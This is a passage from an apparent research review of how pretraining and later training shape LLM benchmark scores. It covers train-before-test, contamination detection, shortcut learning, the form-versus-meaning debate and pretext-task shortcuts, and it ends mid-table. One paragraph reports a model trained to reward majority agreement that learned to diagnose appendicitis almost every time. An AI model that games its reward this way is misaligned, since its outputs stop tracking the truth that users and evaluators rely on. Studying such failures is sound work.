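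### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones improve quickly past some scale. Such jumps are worrying because researchers can't foresee them by testing small models. Performance on both MMLU and GSM8K follows this pattern, and c in the equation is the scale at which the rise begins.

For older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 questions, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, about a seventeenth as much and roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. The overall trend also became smoother. A straight line relating log compute to accuracy explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after.

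Schaeffer and colleagues instead attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise gradually, but its score doesn't change until that answer becomes its first choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this explanation with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities, and the jump on MMLU remained. Accuracy rose smoothly when they used cloze scoring.

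Much of the jump on MMLU therefore seems to mark the point where models learn to use lettered options. This fits the training history of OLMo-7B-0424, which stayed at chance on lettered questions long after cloze scoring showed it had relevant knowledge. The GSM8K evidence is less clear. Practice also moved the jump there to smaller models, but the hundreds of thousands of practice problems may have taught those models some of the math they lacked.

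### Practice can teach the skill as well as the format

The same problem affects the main result. If the newer models were better at multi-step arithmetic because their pretraining text contained more of it, the math practice could have given the older models the same ability, since every model went through the set of about 200 million tokens three times. The gap would then have closed just as it would have if the older models had only learned how to present an answer.

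The GSM8K result shows that 600,000 examples can supply the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage was superficial. Training old models to recreate the gap doesn't show this either, because they may have learned math too. The method assumes that after enough practice, a model's earlier practice no longer matters, but that could be true of a skill as well as of a format.

The MMLU result is easier to interpret because the practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, as Wang and Heckel (2026) note in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Those questions can't have taught much of the law, medicine or history that MMLU covers. Together with the cloze results, this makes familiarity with the format the best explanation of the MMLU gap.

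One way to separate skill from format is to have models practice in one format and test them in another. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with four ways of writing the same answer, such as plain text or a labelled field in a data file. In some cases practice raised accuracy by more than 40 points in the practiced format and by almost nothing in the other three. This is strong evidence that gains from practice can depend on the format. It doesn't show that the models learned nothing else, because a model trained to write answers one way may keep doing so when the grader expects another.

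Scores can also depend on the required format before any practice. When Gan and colleagues changed only the format, the accuracy of a base model with no further training shifted by an average of 22.5 points across six tasks, and by as much as 70 points on ARC.

*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a base Qwen model scored 0 on 200 tasks, although spot checks found that it had reasoned to correct answers. For 167 tasks, the grading program looked for a final line beginning with "ANSWER:", which the model didn't reliably write. If practice raises such a score, the model may have learned to write the line, may reason better when it has to follow a fixed structure, or may have learned the procedure the practice was meant to teach. Evaluators can rule out the first explanation by also scoring the untrained model with a grader that accepts any layout.

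### Practice without worked answers

Large practice sets have other drawbacks. Many tests don't come with one, and the result depends on which one the evaluator chooses. Wang and Heckel trained copies of a small math model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public datasets. The copies' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, differed by more than 16 points.

They propose a method that needs almost no data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has three steps:

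1. Give the model one question with a known answer and reward correct responses.
2. Give it the test questions without their answers. It responds to each one 32 times, and the program rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer.
3. Score the model on the test questions.

Suppose 13 of the 32 responses to a question give the right answer, and no wrong answer is as common. The right answer wins the vote, so training makes the model more likely to give it, even though nobody has told the model it is right. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces the mistake. The second step therefore supplies no new facts or worked solutions, and mostly makes the model more consistent.

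Wang and Heckel used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and on versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. According to published results, those versions beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. After the practice, the gap almost vanished. A small Llama model showed the same pattern:

| Test | Model | Published score | Score after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
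| MATH500 | Base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500 | Trained to reason (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Trained to reason (Oat-Zero) | 14.7% | 12.5% |

The base model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5% is hard to explain by new mathematical knowledge, since the practice included only one answer. Its published score must have greatly understated what it could do. The comparison is imperfect because the scores before practice come from other papers. Oat-Zero did worse after the practice than in its own paper, so either the practice harmed it or the test conditions were different. On MATH500, Oat-Zero's drop accounts for less than 4 of the nearly 44 points by which the gap narrowed.

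Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. This seems right if "reasoning ability" means the ability to find the answer at all. But the practice they gave the models was a short course of reinforcement learning on math problems, and several of the versions compared with the base model had been trained in a similar way. So the base model caught up by learning more than a layout. It probably also became more reliable, and a model that is right every time is more useful than one that is right in 13 of 32 attempts.

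DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead after the practice. Its developers had trained it on responses from a stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that this taught it reasoning that the base model lacked. The exception also makes the method more credible, because if practice equalized every model, we couldn't use it to detect real differences between them.

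Wang and Heckel checked whether practicing on test questions leads models to memorize them. They let models practice on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models hadn't just adapted to the particular questions they practiced on.

The practice can also teach a shortcut. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model was trained with rewards for agreement but without the first step. It ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and was right 25.0% of the time. Always giving the same answer guarantees agreement, so the model was rewarded whether or not its diagnosis was correct. This didn't happen when the first step was included.

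### The same later training from different starting points

Train-before-test compares models that differ in size, data and developer. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of pretraining. They took copies of one model, Olmo 3 7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and gave each the same later training.

The task was to write instructions for a practical goal, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. Another model checked whether the instructions contained a mistake or omission serious enough to prevent success. On 200 examples, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time. The later training first taught the model to imitate procedures taken from web pages, then used reinforcement learning to reward instructions that passed the check.

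Imitation raised scores by 3.4 to 5.4 points, whichever copy of the model was trained. The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. It was 3.56 points for the copy saved a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points for the fully pretrained one.

If the later training had mainly taught the format, the early copy should have gained about as much as the final one. Chang and colleagues also found that formatting errors, such as writing the wrong number of steps, became rare early in pretraining, while scores kept rising. Pretraining must have supplied something besides the format that the later training could build on, perhaps knowledge of how long the nuts need to cook.

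Reinforcement learning can reward good responses only if the model sometimes produces them, so the early copy may have gained little because it rarely succeeded. That doesn't undermine the conclusion, since the final copy's higher rate of success also came from pretraining. A bigger limitation is that pretraining text includes many how-to guides. A model with more pretraining has therefore had more practice at the task, so the result doesn't show whether the ability extends to other kinds of problems.

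### When the model has seen the test itself

Equal practice can't correct for contamination with the test's own items, because it doesn't give the other models the answers that one model has memorized. Outsiders usually can't check the training data for those items. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public statistics on how much their training and test data overlap.

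Researchers therefore look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, compared the probabilities a model assigns to the 24 possible orders of a question's four options. A model that hasn't seen a question is unlikely to rate the published order as the most probable, so if it does, that suggests it has seen the question. When Ni and colleagues tested the method by training a model on known questions, the method was right 71% of the time after one exposure and 91% after ten. Chance would be 50%, so the method gives weak evidence about a question that appeared only once.

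Qin, Xie and colleagues reported more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let the models keep writing after answering. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, often in the original order. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer.

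By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. In one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. ERNIE almost certainly had these tests in its training data, though this doesn't show whether its developers included them on purpose.

A model can reproduce part of a test without having trained on it. All four models that Qin and colleagues tested reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often guess the other. A model may also have trained on a test and still reproduce none of it.

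Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, and its real ability is probably in between. A fresh set of similar problems would give a better estimate.

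Contamination may matter less when a test asks for more than a short, fixed answer. Chang and colleagues added the source web pages for some of their test items to a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, repeating them up to ten times. The models learned to predict those pages almost perfectly, but their scores on the matching items rose by at most 3.3 points for the 7B model and 6.1 for the 32B model. A model that has memorized a page about glazed nuts, for example, still has to turn it into correct instructions. The models also saw only the source pages, not the test items, so this was a milder form of contamination than ERNIE's.

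### Pretraining data chosen to resemble the test

Developers can also build the practice into pretraining by choosing web pages that resemble a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with a method that ranks pages by their similarity to practice examples from benchmarks. A page ranks highly if it is very close to any one example. The researchers then train a simple classifier to predict these rankings, use it to sort billions of pages, and keep the top 10% of the text.

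Models trained on text chosen to match ten common benchmarks needed only 35% to 55% as much compute as models trained on other carefully filtered text to reach the same scores. Contamination doesn't seem to explain this, because in one comparison, removing text that overlapped with the test items lowered the average score only from 62.5% to 62.3%.

The gains were partly specific to the chosen benchmarks. In the largest runs on one collection of web text, models with 7 billion parameters had these average scores:

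| How the researchers chose the text | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten common benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Similar to the 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| A standard quality filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |

Someone who saw only the ten common benchmarks would pick the model in the first row, which is the weakest of the three on the other 39. The effect was stronger when the researchers targeted a single benchmark. In smaller runs, a model trained on text similar to HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on text similar to MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag.

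These results don't show whether the models had learned a subject or a format. The selected pages were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so most were probably ordinary web pages rather than tests, which suggests the models learned something about the subjects. But text similar to MMLU may also include more quizzes with lettered options. Giving the models equal practice on multiple-choice questions would help separate knowledge of the subjects from familiarity with the format. If the HellaSwag model then caught up on MMLU, its low score would have come mostly from unfamiliarity with the format, and if it stayed behind, it probably hadn't learned the subjects.

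## Arguments about what prediction training rewards

Another way to investigate what pretraining teaches is to work out what a model has to learn to do well at the pretraining objective. Some researchers argue that predicting text well requires modeling whatever produced it. Critics reply that text alone can't teach what words mean, or that training often rewards something easier.

### Cross-entropy loss and compression

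The quantity that pretraining lowers is called cross-entropy loss. For a single context, it is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

where p(x) is the true probability that token x comes next and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase 75% of the time and "coffee" follows it otherwise. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives them 0.75 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.81 bits, the lowest possible for a model that sees only this phrase. To do better, a model has to use earlier text, perhaps to work out who ordered what.

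A model's loss also measures how well it can compress text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains. The compression method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, then divides that part in the same way for each following token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the final interval has a width of 0.0625. Specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits, and the loss on those tokens is also 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. Someone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits.

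### The case that good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument is that text has statistical patterns because people with thoughts and feelings wrote it about a world that has its own patterns. A model can at first lower its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, but after that it can improve only by learning about those people and their world.

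In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective announces the culprit's name on the last page. To predict that name reliably, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. Sutskever also describes an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether the review was favorable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. The experiment shows that prediction can teach a useful feature, though a fairly easy one, since favorable words tend to occur together.

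Delétang and colleagues provide some evidence that prediction can teach more general abilities. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. By contrast, a small model trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its size but more than doubled the size of the photographs, so a model can have low loss on one kind of data and still fail on another. Chinchilla's result doesn't show that it understood the photographs, because a program can save a lot of space just by using the similarity between neighboring pixels.

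The argument from compression also has a gap, because pretraining loss doesn't include the size of the model. A short description of many observations usually has to state a general rule, since a list of cases would take too much space, but this holds only if the length of the description includes the rule itself. Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the figure rises to 1,409% if the model counts as part of the compressed file. A large model can therefore lower its training loss by memorizing cases as well as by learning rules. Memorized cases are much less useful for predicting new text, so loss on new text is better evidence for Sutskever's claim.

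### The case that form isn't enough

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only to predict text can't learn meaning. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey. Their reason is that text contains only form, and a model can't learn the relation from one side of it.

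Bender and Koller's main thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can keep up small talk, and if the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" may be a good enough response. But when a bear attacks and the speaker asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a stick is. Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

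One objection is that the web contains far more text than two people's messages, including plenty about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses. This reply assumes that memorization is the only alternative to grasping meaning. If the octopus had learned from descriptions how sharp, heavy and flexible things behave, it could respond to new messages. Sutskever and the critics disagree about whether prediction teaches such rules.

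Bender and Koller's second example is a hypothetical model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it couldn't learn to run programs, because the code doesn't contain that information. Other researchers pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

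That condition seems unnecessary. If a unit test specifies that a function should return 12, the model has to predict "12", and it will predict it better if it can work out what the function does. Ordinary training therefore rewards some ability to run programs without anyone pointing out the tests. The reward may be small if the model can often copy the number from a nearby comment.

Sutskever notes that models trained only on text represent red as more similar to orange than to blue, and suggests that visual information gradually gets into text. A model would learn these similarities faster from images, but enough text can make up for much of the difference. Bender and Koller had already called similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". A model could represent all the similarities between colors and still be unable to pick out a red object.

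Both points can be true, because competence at a task may not require meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. They accept this for translation. If a model trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as one trained on translated pairs, they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail in new situations matters more for competence. The success of today's chatbots doesn't test this prediction, because their training goes well beyond predicting text, and Bender and Koller's argument applies only to models trained on nothing else.

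### How much a good cue leaves to gain

Even if understanding would lower the loss, a cue may provide most of the benefit. Suppose a passage can continue in two equally common ways, and a model that understands it can always tell which is right. A cue in the wording points to the right continuation 90% of the time. A model that uses only the cue does best by giving the indicated continuation a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is then

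−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

If one token in 10,000 is of this kind, the average over all tokens is much smaller:

| What the model uses | Loss per affected token | Contribution to average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the cue nor the skill | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |
| The cue, with a probability of 0.99 | 0.677 bits | 0.000068 bits |
| The cue, with a probability of 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.000047 bits |
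| The skill | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The cue alone provides 53% of the possible reduction in loss. Learning the skill as well would lower the average loss by only about 0.00005 bits per token. A cue that was right 99% of the time would leave even less to gain, with a remaining loss of 0.081 bits per affected token.

The detective novel offers an equally small reward. If a model assigns equal probability to ten suspects, naming the culprit with certainty instead saves 3.32 bits, or about 0.00003 bits per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens. A model could also get some of this saving by learning a habit of the genre, such as making the culprit the least suspicious character, much as it could gain marks on a multiple-choice test by picking the longest option.

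Training can still have plenty to learn from when the average is small. A trillion tokens would include 100 million affected ones, and the cue would fail on 10 million of those. A well-calibrated model that relied on the cue would incur a loss of 3.32 bits on each failure. These failures could eventually teach it the skill, another cue, or a list of exceptions. A small model might reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity for something more common. The calculation gives the size of the reward but doesn't predict how a given model will respond to it.

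### When loss can't tell two models apart

Prediction training doesn't reward a model for knowing a subject over relying on a cue if the cue never fails in the training data. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in that data, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. If the longest option is right on every exam page in a dataset, a model that knows the subjects and a model that looks for the longest option can predict the answers equally well. More pages from the same source won't help distinguish them.

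Varied data makes perfect agreement between a cue and a skill unlikely. If the two agree on 90% of items, and the items are independent, the chance that they agree on all of 100 items is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Varied data can also reward a skill in more kinds of text. Knowing some chemistry helps a model predict textbooks, forum discussions and exam answers, whereas a rule about the length of answer options only helps with exams.

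A model can still fit varied data with several narrow rules instead of one general rule. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found this when they trained small networks to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and division by 5, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The general rule, which is to add the next number and take the remainder, works for a list of any length.

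Recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update an internal summary, used what they learned from lists of one length on lists of other lengths. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gained almost nothing from training on other lengths and sometimes did worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learned a separate solution for each length. Networks that carried over less from one length to another also did worse on lists longer than any they had trained on. Both types could succeed on the lengths in the training data, so networks that did equally well there could have learned very different rules.

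The layout of the training examples also greatly affected how many were needed. With lists of up to 20 numbers and division by 5, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the running remainders after the whole list, but about 2 million when it had to give each remainder as it read each number. These were small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, so a large language model might apply more of what it learns at one length to other lengths. But the results show that training on varied data doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general rule, and that a change of format can make the same rule far harder to learn.

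### Easy features and reliable features

A network may rely on a feature that is easier to use even when the data contains a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "predictivity" for how reliable a feature is and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it. They created artificial data with a core feature that matched the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it equally often or less. They made the shortcut more available by increasing its size in the input, then measured how much more a network relied on it than the best possible classifier would.

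When both features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the more available feature, the shortcut, even though it was less reliable. In one set of experiments, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large in the input as the core feature. Deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones.

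Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with two layers and a common type of nonlinear unit, called ReLU. The shortcut influences the output more than the core feature does if

aₛμₛ > a_cμ_c

where a is a feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. For a predictivity of 90%, μ is 1.28, and for 85% it is 1.04. The shortcut therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The derivation depends on several approximations, and the condition only shows which feature has more influence, not how much more. In linear networks, which just add up weighted inputs, availability made no difference.

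A similar effect appeared in photographs of birds, where the network could use the background as a shortcut. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's color made the network better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds. For a language model, the length of an answer may be a much more available feature than its truth, but these experiments tested only classifiers.

Another source of shortcuts is an imbalance in the data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed linear networks trained on examples that fall into groups, some much larger than others. In photographs of pets, for example, dark cats might be common and light cats rare. If the groups' average inputs are at right angles to one another, the weight the trained network gives to a group's pattern has the size

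w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the examples, m is the size of its average input, and v is the average variation within groups. Take m = 1 and v = 0.5. A group with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The common pattern therefore dominates mainly when examples within a group vary a lot.

The network also learns the common pattern faster. Its error on each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to v + πm², which is 0.95 for the common pattern and 0.55 for the rare one when v = 0.5. When the error on the common pattern has fallen to 5% of its starting value, the error on the rare one is still 18% of its starting value.

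This result is compatible with the finding that linear networks have no bias toward available features, because the two concern different questions. Hermann and colleagues asked whether a network relies on an easy feature more than the data justify. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the data, which uses the shortcut because most examples support it. The problem there comes from the data, so adding exceptions to the shortcut should help. Lim and colleagues did find that a shortcut was less available when it correlated less strongly with the correct label.

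### Whether pretraining makes shortcuts less attractive

Pretraining could change which features are easy to use. Lim and colleagues tested this by training image networks to tell dogs from cats. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark, so color was a good shortcut. In the test set, color did not help identify the animal. A network trained from scratch relied heavily on color. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied more on the animal's other features.

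ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had been trained on this task, or something close to it, before the color shortcut appeared. The result therefore may not mean that broad pretraining made the network less prone to shortcuts. Removing dogs and cats from ImageNet before pretraining would show whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar animals.

Pretraining on ImageNet didn't always prevent shortcuts. Lim and colleagues also trained a pretrained network to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, using photographs in which 95% of each kind appeared on the matching background. It recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. ImageNet includes many kinds of birds, so having seen similar objects before isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts. Since the network learned ImageNet from labels, not by predicting missing parts of the data, neither result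 is strong evidence about next-token prediction.

### What theory settles

Low training loss can't prove competence, because a model that uses a shortcut can have the same loss if the shortcut never fails in the data. But the claim that prediction training rewards only shortcuts can't be true in general, because learning a skill lowers the loss wherever a shortcut fails and the skill would have worked.

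We can't tell from theory whether a large language model will learn competence or shortcuts. That depends on how often the shortcuts' cues fail, how available the alternatives are, and what the model's architecture makes easy to learn, and nobody has measured all of these for web text. Sutskever seems to share some of this uncertainty. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described pretraining data as the world projected onto text, but said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He suspects that developers add to the problem by designing later training around evaluations. It is also hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, so it might make a mistake only because the data covered a topic poorly.

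Experiments can test this more directly. Researchers can change the pretraining task and see which skills change, as they have done with a path-finding puzzle that models fail to learn through ordinary next-token training. They can also train a model on data from a known system, such as planetary orbits, and check whether it has learned the law behind the data.

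## Experiments that change the pretraining task or its data

Designers choose a pretraining task because they expect a network to need some skill to solve it, but the task can contain unintended cues that give the network an easier way. To test for this, researchers can block the suspected shortcut, train a new model and see whether it learns more.

### Sentence pairs and topic

BERT was pretrained both to fill in masked words and to predict whether the second of two stretches of text directly followed the first. Half the time it did, and half the time it came from another document. BERT's designers hoped that this second task, next-sentence prediction, would teach the model how sentences relate to each other, which matters for tasks such as natural language inference.

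Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suspected that a model could succeed at next-sentence prediction by comparing topics. If the first stretch of text is about volcanoes and the second is about football, they probably come from different documents, and the model doesn't have to follow either one. Lan and colleagues therefore designed sentence-order prediction, in which both stretches are neighbors in the same document and the model has to tell whether they are in the right order. The topic is the same either way, so it no longer helps.

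They then trained three versions of a small model to fill in masked words, and trained two of those versions on one of the sentence tasks as well. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on either sentence task.

| Extra pretraining task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
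| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did very well on its own task but couldn't tell which of two neighboring stretches of text came first. The model trained on sentence order did fairly well on both tasks. Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches a model only to detect a change of topic. The scores fit that conclusion, but the network might represent some information about order that its answers don't use, because its training never required them to.

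Replacing next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction raised benchmark scores modestly. Accuracy on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, was 61.7% with no sentence task, 62.3% with next-sentence prediction and 64.0% with sentence order. On natural language inference, the kind of task that next-sentence prediction was meant to help, the three scores were 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.0%. Sentence order may also have cues that a model can learn without following the argument, since a passage that begins with "However" or "She" is more likely to come second.

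### Image puzzles

Researchers who pretrain networks on unlabelled photographs have found stranger shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch and colleagues (2015) showed a network two patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They wanted the network to learn about objects, since someone who recognizes a cat's face and ear knows that the ear goes above the face.

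A network can avoid recognizing what the patches show by matching lines that run from one patch into the next. Doersch and colleagues expected that and left gaps between the patches, but the network also used a flaw in camera lenses. A lens bends different colors by slightly different amounts, so the colors in a photograph separate a little, in a pattern that depends on the distance and direction from the center. A network that detects this pattern can work out where in the photograph each patch came from and then compare the two positions without recognizing anything.

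Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when the network treated some patches as similar although they had only their position in common. To check, they trained a network to predict a patch's position in the photograph from that patch alone, and it did surprisingly well on some photographs. They fixed the problem by removing part of the color information, for example by randomly dropping two of the three color channels.

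Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, trained a network to put nine shuffled tiles back in order. Neighboring tiles tend to have continuous edges and similar brightness, so the researchers left random gaps between the tiles and gave each tile the same average brightness and contrast to keep the network from relying on these cues. They also shifted the color channels slightly to disguise chromatic aberration, a lens error that can reveal a tile's position. Without the gaps, the network solved more puzzles but detected objects less well after further training.

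Each of these repairs requires someone to think of the shortcut first. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer and colleagues (2020) tried to remove shortcuts without identifying them in advance. They trained a second network to alter each image so that the pretraining task became as hard as possible, with a penalty for large changes. The main network then had to learn from what remained, which generally improved the features it learned. The method assumes that the features easiest to use are the least valuable. This won't always be true, so the method could also remove useful features.

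### Pretraining on shuffled words

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the pretraining data but kept the usual masked-word prediction task. After shuffling, a model can't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". If pretraining helps on benchmarks because it teaches grammar, these models should have done badly.

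Sinha and colleagues pretrained models on sentences whose words had been shuffled. After fine-tuning on each task, these models did nearly as well as a normally pretrained model on most of GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. They lost the most on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word pretraining succeeds mainly because models learn which words tend to occur together, which gives them a good start for fine-tuning.

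The result most clearly shows a weakness in the benchmarks. If a model pretrained on scrambled sentences can score nearly as well as a normal model, the normal model's score is poor evidence that it has learned grammar. The design resembles a partial-input test, except that the researchers remove information from the pretraining text instead of the question.

The shuffling experiment by Sinha and colleagues is weaker evidence about what normal pretraining teaches. A normal model could have learned a lot of grammar that hardly affects its GLUE score. The shuffled models could also have learned some word order from the normal sentences used in fine-tuning. *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (Abdou et al., 2022) pointed out that the shuffling was incomplete, because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long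 word stayed in order. It also found language tasks outside GLUE that require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn in fine-tuning.

### A path with one hard step

The way models are trained on next-token prediction can also create a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small task to expose it. The model gets a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node, and has to write out the path from the center to the end of one arm.

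An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, then gives the start, 4, and the target, 7. The right answer is "4 8 2 7". A person can easily find it by working backwards from 7, because 2 leads to 7, 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8.

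During training, the model predicts each number in the answer while seeing the correct numbers before it. This standard practice is called teacher forcing. It divides the task into three predictions:

1. After "4", the model has to choose between 8, 9 and 5. All three are connected to 4, so it has to look ahead to see which one leads to 7.
2. After "4 8", it only has to find the connection that starts at 8 and copy the other end, which is 2.
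3. After "4 8 2", it finds the connection that starts at 2 and copies 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements. The rule gives the right answer at every step where it applies. But once a model has learned the rule, it learns about finding a path only from the first prediction, not from the second or third.

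Learning from that one prediction is hard because a partial solution doesn't improve it. Working backwards takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them will usually make the first choice wrong. Suppose a path takes four steps and the model could perform any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations solves the task, and the rest do no better than guessing, so training can't improve the model gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

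Their experiments fit this account. They trained three models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different node numbers. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly on all but the largest graphs. On new graphs, they picked an arm at random. To test for copying, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

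The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs with five nodes per path, including the start. The last three columns give its accuracy when Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the task.

| Arms | Normal training | Path written backwards | Earlier answers hidden | Only the first node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
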